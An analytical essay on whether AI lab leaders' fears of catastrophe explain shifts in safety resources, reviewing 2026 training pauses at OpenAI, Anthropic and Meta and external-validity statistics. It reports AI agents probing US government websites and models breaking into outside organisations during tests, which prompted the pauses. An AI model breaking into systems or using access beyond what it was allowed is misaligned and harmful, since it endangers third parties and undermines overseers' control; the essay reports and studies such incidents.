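OpenAI interrupted the slowdown on 28 August by restarting its largest run, according to its post *Path to Astra*. By 25 September it had again paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported. On 28 September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The same day, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should have to document their safeguards before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

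Executives ignored two employees before July, but by September researchers' concerns could stop a flagship model. Staff seem to have gained influence after a series of incidents showed that such concerns were realistic.

That influence had limits. In the autumn OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been pressing for AI designs that people can still monitor. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and called for a stronger safety culture. Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, recounts that, as far as Robinson knew, none of the colleagues he had met at OpenAI had experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. The four departures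 hardly changed OpenAI's headcount, but they show how safety can lose experienced staff while it gains compute, and a single measure of a leader's fear cannot predict both.

### Anthropic's steps from August to November

Amodei had already made his worry about AI public before 2026, and in January he published a 20,000-word warning, *The Adolescence of Technology*. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Most of the known changes in safety resources came after July, although they could have come in January if Amodei's belief alone had been enough to cause them.

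After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations, which it disclosed on 30 July. On 31 August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside evaluators and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Less than two weeks earlier, it had reportedly seen no need to slow down. The two statements may be compatible if the paused work was a small part of Anthropic's overall work.

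Anthropic then moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. On 30 November Amodei announced that more than 100 others would follow, including some senior team leaders, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, or longer if safety had not improved enough.

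The staff moves were large compared with outside counts of safety staff. In March, an estimate based on public profiles put Anthropic's safety staff at 119, so adding 100 people would be an increase of 84%. But Anthropic said that estimate was too low, and if it had 300 safety staff, the increase would be a third.

Amodei said the delay was not a response to any incident, or to a credible concern that one had happened. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, he wrote that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time. Of the four cases, this one best fits the belief account, because a worried leader gave up something valuable without an accident that month forcing him to. But Amodei had been worried for years, so his worry alone cannot explain why the delay came in November.

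New evidence about the speed of development may explain the timing. In November METR, a non-profit evaluator, reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI was probably a large part of the reason. Many people then concluded that dangerous AI might arrive sooner, as thezvi describes in *AI #194*. Amodei could have reached the same conclusion earlier from Anthropic's internal data. His estimate of the danger over the next year might then have risen even if his estimate of the overall danger had not.

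Another possibility is that waiting had become less likely to put a lab behind its rivals. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley argued that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn. He also thought that Chinese labs had fallen behind because Anthropic and OpenAI had made their models harder to copy. As in the two-lab example, a rival's caution can make a leader more careful even if the leader's fear hasn't changed.

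Anthropic's new rule about its own models also suggests that competition from rivals limits what it does alone. Amodei wants a law that would bar a much more capable model from helping to develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, with safety research exempt once the model is cleared for internal use. Amodei would thus accept a much longer wait if every lab had to observe it.

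The delay may also have been a smaller sacrifice than it appears. Another commenter, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would spend the time on later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic had released a new model, Claude Fable 5.2, earlier in November. But a routine pause would not explain why Anthropic moved senior team leaders to safety work. Some of their new work serves both safety and business, such as better security for the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, many of which a profit-minded company would also want to fix.

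### Why Anthropic's share price proves little

Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9%, to $106.45 on the day it announced the training delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rise is not enough to show that investors reward safety, let alone that Anthropic delayed the model to please them.

Economists who study how news affects share prices first estimate how the share would have moved without the news. They subtract that from the actual return to get the abnormal return:

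$$AR = R - (\alpha + \beta R_m)$$

Here $R$ is the share's return that day and $R_m$ is the market's return. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how the share normally moves with the market, and researchers usually estimate them from months of earlier trading. Anthropic had listed on 19 November, so 30 November was only its seventh day of trading.

The share was too new for anyone to know how unusual a 15.9% rise was. If its daily price moves had a standard deviation of 8%, a move that large in either direction would happen by chance about one day in twenty. If the standard deviation was 4%, chance would be a very poor explanation for the rise.

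Even a clearly abnormal return would not show which news investors liked. Amodei's essay was more than 4,000 words long and also called for new laws that might burden Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic. Investors may have expected better security to prevent an expensive theft, or taken the delay as a sign that Anthropic was comfortably ahead. They may also have been reacting to another event that day. To narrow this down, a researcher would need the minute the essay appeared and the prices just before and after.

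The rise also came after the decision, so it cannot have been the cause. At most, Anthropic's leaders could have expected investors to react well. They had already raised $81 billion by then, so a bad reaction was less dangerous than it would have been two weeks earlier.

### Meta's delay

Zuckerberg had given no sign of sharing Amodei's worry. In July he criticised other developers for trying to build "some kind of singular AI". Transformer reported that he told the New York Times no single superintelligence could be aligned with everyone at once. In August, a trade publication ran the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* when OpenAI announced its pause.

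In mid-September, however, Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He implied in the same remarks that the whole industry did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). On the pure belief account, a leader who plays down catastrophe would not have delayed a model for safety, so this case counts against that account.

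Shortly before the delay, on 5 August, Meta disclosed that a Muse model had broken into another company during a security test. That incident and the legal and political risk it created are the most likely explanation for the delay. Zuckerberg could foresee that another break-in could bring lawsuits, hearings and new rules, whether or not he feared human extinction.

Investors probably weren't asking for a delay. Meta's second-quarter results had just shown slower revenue growth and a 55% rise in expenses, which gave it a reason to release products sooner. But the evidence for the safety motive comes from Zuckerberg, and a company whose model was late for technical reasons would also prefer to cite safety. The later launch also may not have changed the share of Meta's resources that went to safety, since the same number of people could have kept running the same tests for longer.

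### Do earlier beliefs decide how a lab responds?

Even if incidents determine when labs act, one could still argue that leaders' beliefs determine how the labs respond. Pachocki had been worried for three years when the breach happened, and by then he was one of the two people who allocated OpenAI's research compute. A lab whose leaders had never taken such risks seriously might have fixed the security flaw and changed nothing else. Belief would then affect how strongly a lab responds to an incident, much as cash affected how strongly overconfidence mattered in the study of overconfident executives.

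A leader's belief can continue to influence a lab through its rules and staff after the leader's attention has moved elsewhere. OpenAI had its framework ready when Astra's results came in. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic works hard at a safety culture among its technical staff, but that even Anthropic's is far from sufficient. Anthropic also reviewed its old test runs because of a breach at a rival, and Google disclosed its own break-ins after the Wall Street Journal inquired.

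All four companies found in 2026 that their models had broken into outside organisations, so their responses allow a rough comparison.

| Company | Disclosed break-ins | Leader's earlier public view | Known response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | Altman feared extinction in 2015 and sounded calmer from late 2023 | Paused training and moved resources to safety within a month |
| Anthropic | 30 July | Amodei put the chance of catastrophe at 10–25% | Paused some training by 31 August; later moved staff and delayed pretraining |
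| Meta | 5 August | Zuckerberg played down the danger of AI escaping control | Delayed a model |
| Google | 18 September | Hassabis often warned of extreme risks | Announced its next flagship model, Argon, within two weeks |

Anthropic and Meta are in the order the defender would expect, but OpenAI and Google are not. Altman had been distancing himself from traditional AI safety in April, yet OpenAI acted faster than Anthropic. Google's visible response was weaker than Meta's, although Hassabis had warned about extreme risks for years. However, Hassabis had stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind by the time Google disclosed its break-ins, and Google may have made changes it did not announce.

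The incidents were not equally serious either. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on a large scale and used a previously unknown flaw, whereas Google's model guessed passwords or found them in public. OpenAI's stronger response may reflect how much worse its incident was. Isolating the effect of belief would require labs with different leaders and equally serious incidents, which these four do not provide.

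Leaders could also widely share a belief and still not act on it. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who has talked at length with Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, wrote in July that all three agree AI might destroy the world, but that they are very competitive and each thinks it safest if he gets there first. Irving pointed out that each could already slow the other labs down by slowing his own. OpenAI announced its pause a few weeks after Transformer quoted him, and only after its agents had broken into another company.

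Even if the defender is right, leaders' beliefs would be of limited use for forecasting safety's share of compute in a particular year. Suppose a worried leader raises that share by six percentage points after a serious incident, a calm leader raises it by two, and neither changes it otherwise. Each lab has a 25% chance of a serious incident in any year, independently of the other. The worried leader's lab then has the larger increase in 25% of years, and the calm leader's lab has it in about 19%, when only that lab has an incident. In the remaining 56%, neither lab changes safety's share.

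## Which findings still carry over, and how wide is the uncertainty?

Four decisions in three years are too few to yield a rule for forecasting safety budgets, so a forecaster may want to borrow one from research on thousands of companies. That research may differ from the lab's case in the people, the belief, the outcome or the setting. The survey of finance chiefs differs in all four. It covers finance chiefs' expected earnings and investment at established companies, while the forecaster needs to know how lab founders' expectations of catastrophe affect safety spending at a lab in a race.

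### Reweighting an effect for a new population

Arithmetic can correct for some differences. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures how a treatment works in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average, so the overall result from Los Angeles would be wrong for New York. But if the treatment affects people of the same age equally in both cities, researchers can average the Los Angeles results using New York's mix of ages:

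$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

The left side is the probability of outcome $y$ in New York if everyone there received treatment $x$. The variable $z$ is age, and the asterisk marks quantities for New York.

The same calculation works for companies. Suppose that when a chief executive becomes one unit more convinced that some kind of work matters, the budget for that work rises by 0.05 units at companies with strong boards and by 0.30 units at companies with dominant founders. In a sample where 70% of companies have strong boards and 30% have dominant founders, the average effect is 0.125. If the split among labs is 20% and 80%, their average effect is 0.25, or twice as large. A forecaster who knows the split can calculate this without measuring the effect at any lab.

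The answer is right only if founder control is the reason for the difference. Pearl and Bareinboim show the danger by replacing age with language skill, which tends to go with age but doesn't affect the treatment or the outcome. If New Yorkers are more skilled because they learn languages younger, the Los Angeles result already applies to them, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. If they are more skilled because they are older, the result needs adjusting. The data on skill can look identical in both cases, so researchers have to know why the cities differ.

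Founder control could be a stand-in for spare cash. Suppose the effect is 0.35 at any company with spare cash and 0.05 at any company without it. If five in six founder-run companies in the sample had spare cash and none of the others did, the averages would still be 0.30 for founder-run companies and 0.05 for the others. But if only one lab in five has spare cash, the correct figure for labs is 0.11, less than half of 0.25.

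The simple formula also fails when the belief changes the moderator. Anthropic's founders set up their trust partly because they worried about safety, so the strength of the lab's board depends partly on what its leaders believed. The weights should then reflect how common strong boards would be if founders were worried about safety, which may differ from how common they are now.

### A product that no sampled company makes

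Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of causes and effects and mark every mechanism that might work differently in the new population. Leaving a mechanism unmarked means claiming that it works the same way in both populations. If every mechanism is marked, the original study provides no information about the new population.

A forecaster could defend applying the link between a leader's power and the budget to AI labs without adjustment, because a chief executive whom nobody can overrule can move staff between departments at a lab much as at a carmaker. Applying the link between a leader's beliefs and what the leader wants to spend without adjustment is much harder to defend, because the companies in these studies did not sell anything that their own chief executives thought might end humanity.

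Reweighting cannot deal with that difference, because it needs an effect measured at companies that have the feature. In the invented example, the effect of conviction on the budget can be written as

$$\text{effect} = 0.05 + 0.25F + \theta D$$

where $F$ is 1 for a company with a dominant founder and $D$ is 1 for a company whose product might end humanity. Since $D$ is zero for every company in the sample, the data fit equally well whatever $\theta$ is. A million more ordinary companies would not help.

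In *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026) study how much researchers can still conclude in such cases. They use Egami and Hartman's distinction between differences in who is in the sample, which reweighting can often correct, and differences in the setting itself. Data from a few settings allow only a few comparisons between settings, however many people each contains.

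Boyarsky and colleagues use the example of microcredit, small loans to poor households, which researchers had tested in seven countries. They set one country's result aside and tried to predict it from the other six. Six countries give five independent comparisons, but the model had nine terms for how the countries' lending conditions could matter. The data therefore left at least four combinations of those terms undetermined, and without further assumptions the predicted effect could be any number.

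They then assumed that no term exceeded a set size, that more expensive credit did not make loans more beneficial, and that squares and combinations of lending conditions mattered no more than any single condition. These three assumptions narrowed the range for Bosnia to between 37 and 127 units of household revenue, which included the 80 found in the experiment there. For Morocco, where the experiment had found 81, the range still ran from −1,653 to 4,763. Morocco's lending conditions differed from the average of the other countries mostly in ways for which those countries provided no evidence.

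Even the Bosnian prediction was fragile. Allowing for sampling error widened its range to between −1,070 and 1,407, and under a weaker version of the third assumption, it was unclear whether the loans helped or hurt.

AI labs are more like Morocco than Bosnia, because the corporate samples don't vary on the most important dimension, which is whether a company's product could be catastrophic. A forecaster could assume that such a product changes the effect by no more than a dominant founder does, which is 0.25 in either direction. The estimate of 0.25 for labs then becomes a range from 0 to 0.50. Doubling the cap widens the range to −0.25 to 0.75. Both caps come from the forecaster's theory of how leaders behave. A negative effect is possible in theory, because leaders in a race may respond to fear by hurrying.

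### The range for one new setting

Effects also vary between ordinary companies, often for reasons that nobody has identified. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, usually reports an average effect and a confidence interval that shows how precisely the studies have measured that average. Someone making a forecast for one new setting needs a prediction interval, which also allows for the differences between settings:

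$$\text{mean} \pm t \times \sqrt{\tau^2 + SE^2}$$

Here $SE$ is the standard error of the mean and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true effects across settings. The multiplier $t$ depends on the number of studies and is about 2.1 for twenty studies.

Suppose twenty studies find a mean correlation of 0.15, with a standard error of 0.03 and a between-study standard deviation ($\tau$) of 0.15. The 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 0.09 to 0.21, so the average effect is clearly positive. The 95% prediction interval for the effect in a new setting runs from about −0.17 to 0.47, and there is roughly a one-in-six chance that this effect is negative. Even an unlimited number of studies, which would reduce the standard error to zero, would only narrow the prediction interval to between −0.14 and 0.44.

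*CEO overconfidence and firm performance* (Miao, Coombs and colleagues, 2023) pooled 50 samples and corrected for measurement error. The mean correlation between a chief executive's overconfidence and the firm's performance was 0.13, with a confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.17. The standard deviation of the true correlations was 0.15, larger than the mean.

Miao and colleagues give a range of −0.07 to 0.32 for the middle 80% of true correlations. Putting their figures into the formula above gives a 95% prediction interval of about −0.17 to 0.43. In about one in five new settings, greater overconfidence among chief executives would be associated with worse performance.

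Miao and colleagues tried to explain why the correlation varied across samples. It was 0.15 in countries with assertive cultures and 0.05 in less assertive ones, but among the assertive countries the true correlations still had a standard deviation of 0.16. The comparison closest to AI labs uses only two samples from high-technology industries, with a mean correlation of 0.03, and four from low-technology industries, with a mean of 0.18. The difference between the two groups was not significant, which is unsurprising with six samples. A forecaster who used the high-technology figure for AI labs would expect almost no effect, and using the overall mean instead would make the expected effect four times as large.

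Even the wide interval is too narrow for AI labs. It is valid only if the new setting resembles a random draw from the settings already studied, as another company in another country might. It also concerns the effect of overconfidence on performance, so it does not directly forecast how any belief affects a budget. It is mainly useful as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty. If researchers cannot predict the effect of a familiar trait in an ordinary company more precisely than this, they should not claim more precision about the effect of fear of catastrophe at Anthropic.

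### Organisations that resemble labs more closely

A forecaster could reduce the problem by choosing companies that are more like labs. Three groups are natural candidates.

| Group | Who is in control | Spending that might resemble safety work | Main difference from a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms owned by charitable foundations | A foundation with a stated purpose | Work that serves the purpose at the expense of profit | Many are mature firms in settled industries |
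| Non-profit hospitals | A board, with no shareholders | Free care and other benefits to the community | A careless rival does not endanger the hospital's own patients |
| Founder-run research firms, such as some drug developers | A founder, often with large investors | Tests for side effects | Regulators require much of the testing |

Foundation-owned firms, such as the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, look most like OpenAI, whose foundation appoints the directors. But such a foundation often does good by giving away dividends from profits the company has already earned, while OpenAI's safety work uses researchers and chips that the company could otherwise use to compete. A study of foundations' grants would therefore reveal little about how their companies divide staff.

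Non-profit hospitals are the best group to measure. American tax rules require them to report what they spend on free care and other community benefits in set categories, and there are enough hospitals for statistical analysis. A researcher could ask hospital executives how much they value such care and compare the answers with later spending. The result would show whether convictions about a public benefit affect budgets in organizations without shareholders, but not whether they do when spending more on that benefit means falling behind competitors.

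Founder-run drug developers most resemble AI labs in their daily work, since they invest heavily in research and often compete to be first. Their founders can also hold strong views about what the research is for. But these companies can't sell a drug until it has passed trials, and they can expect lawsuits if they harm patients, so much of their safety spending would be the same under any founder. A weak relation between founders' beliefs and safety testing might therefore only reflect the law.

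The corporate studies described so far do not report separate effects for any of these groups. The Swedish comparison comes closest for ownership, but its figure for private firms averages over those owned by families, parent companies and the state. Studying the groups together would help to separate the effects of some moderators, but ordinary listed companies and the three groups give at most three independent comparisons. If a lab differs from ordinary companies in five ways (charitable control, founder power, dependence on research, the intensity of its race and the danger of its product), at least two combinations of their effects would remain undetermined.

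Evidence from a group more similar to AI labs is also less useful when there are few studies of it. Suppose five studies of founder-run research firms had a $\tau$ of only 0.05 and a standard error of 0.05. With five studies, $t$ is about 3.2, so the prediction interval would be 0.45 wide, compared with 0.64 for the twenty mixed studies above. With three such studies, $t$ would rise to 12.7 and the interval would be wider than the full range of possible correlations.

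### Leaders matter more where less constrains them

The finding that carries over best is that executives' traits matter more where they have more discretion. *Nothing Ventured, Nothing Gained* (Burkhard, Sirén and colleagues, 2022) pooled 199 studies of overconfident chief executives and generally found a stronger link between overconfidence and performance where managers have more discretion. Wernicke and colleagues found the same tendency for social responsibility. The two analyses agree even though they use different methods and concern different outcomes. The reason for the result also does not depend on what the company sells, since an executive's preference cannot affect a budget that someone else controls.

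The finding applies to any preference, including indifference to safety. Suppose one leader wants to give safety 20% of their lab's compute and another wants to give it 2%, while pressure from investors and rivals pulls every lab towards 8%. If each leader can move the share only a fifth of the way towards their own preference, the labs end up at 10.4% and 6.8%. If each can move it four-fifths of the way, they end up at 17.6% and 3.2%. Giving leaders more freedom widens the gap between the labs from 3.6 to 14.4 percentage points, but it does not make the leaders more careful.

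A forecaster should give a wider range for a lab whose leader faces few constraints, and raise the central estimate only if there is separate evidence about what that leader wants.

### The direction of a belief's effect

The direction of an effect carries over only weakly, because the same trait can push different kinds of spending in opposite directions. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Do CEOs Matter*, overconfident chief executives tend to be more innovative but less likely to invest in social responsibility. Kunz and Sonnenholzner (2022), in *Managerial overconfidence*, reviewed evidence on whether overconfidence makes organisations more resilient and found a negative effect through takeovers but a partly positive one through financing preferences. Wang, Devine and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Leaders and Corporate Social Responsibility*, describe earlier findings about leaders'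 influence on social responsibility as inconsistent.

These findings suggest that an overconfident leader would spend more on safety work if it resembles innovation, and less if it resembles social responsibility. Safety work at a lab has features of both, so the forecast depends on which analogy is used.

The direction is more dependable when the belief is about profit, as it was for the finance chiefs. A lab leader who expects customers to pay for reliable agents has a clear reason to invest in reliability. The corporate evidence can therefore support a forecast that dual-purpose safety work will grow when leaders expect it to sell, but not the same forecast for work that customers will not pay for.

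The overconfidence studies suggest a limit on how confident anyone should be in predicting how a leader's fear of catastrophe affects safety spending. Even after 50 samples of the same trait and the same general outcome, there is only about an 80% chance that the effect in a new setting will have the expected sign. A forecaster who expects a more frightened leader to spend more on safety has no comparable samples, and in some models the effect reverses. Unless evidence from inside the particular lab supports the forecast, the forecaster's confidence should be lower than 80%.

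### The size of the effect

The size of the effect does not carry over. Suppose a lab gives 6% of its compute to safety and its leader's estimate of the chance of catastrophe rises from 10% to 25%. Multiplying the 15-point increase by the finance-chief survey's coefficient of 0.6 would predict that safety's share rises by nine points, to 15%. Multiplying the 150% relative increase by 0.6 would predict that the share grows by 90%, to 11.4%. Neither result is meaningful, because the coefficient relates growth in investment to growth in expected earnings, not to changes in the estimated probability of a catastrophe.

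Correlations avoid the problem of units, but they depend on how much the leaders in a sample differ. A group of lab leaders who all worry a great deal would show a weak correlation even if worry strongly affected each of them.

An estimate based on data from the labs themselves would be better, but it might not stay accurate. Munger (2019) argues in *Knowledge Decays* that findings lose validity when the things researchers study change quickly, and he treats time as another way a new setting can differ from the old one. Gennaioli and colleagues could pool eight years of company data because a finance chief's job in 2012 was much the same as in 2005. OpenAI found in July 2026 that its own agents had broken into someone else's systems, so a coefficient estimated from its earlier budgets might not predict its later ones.
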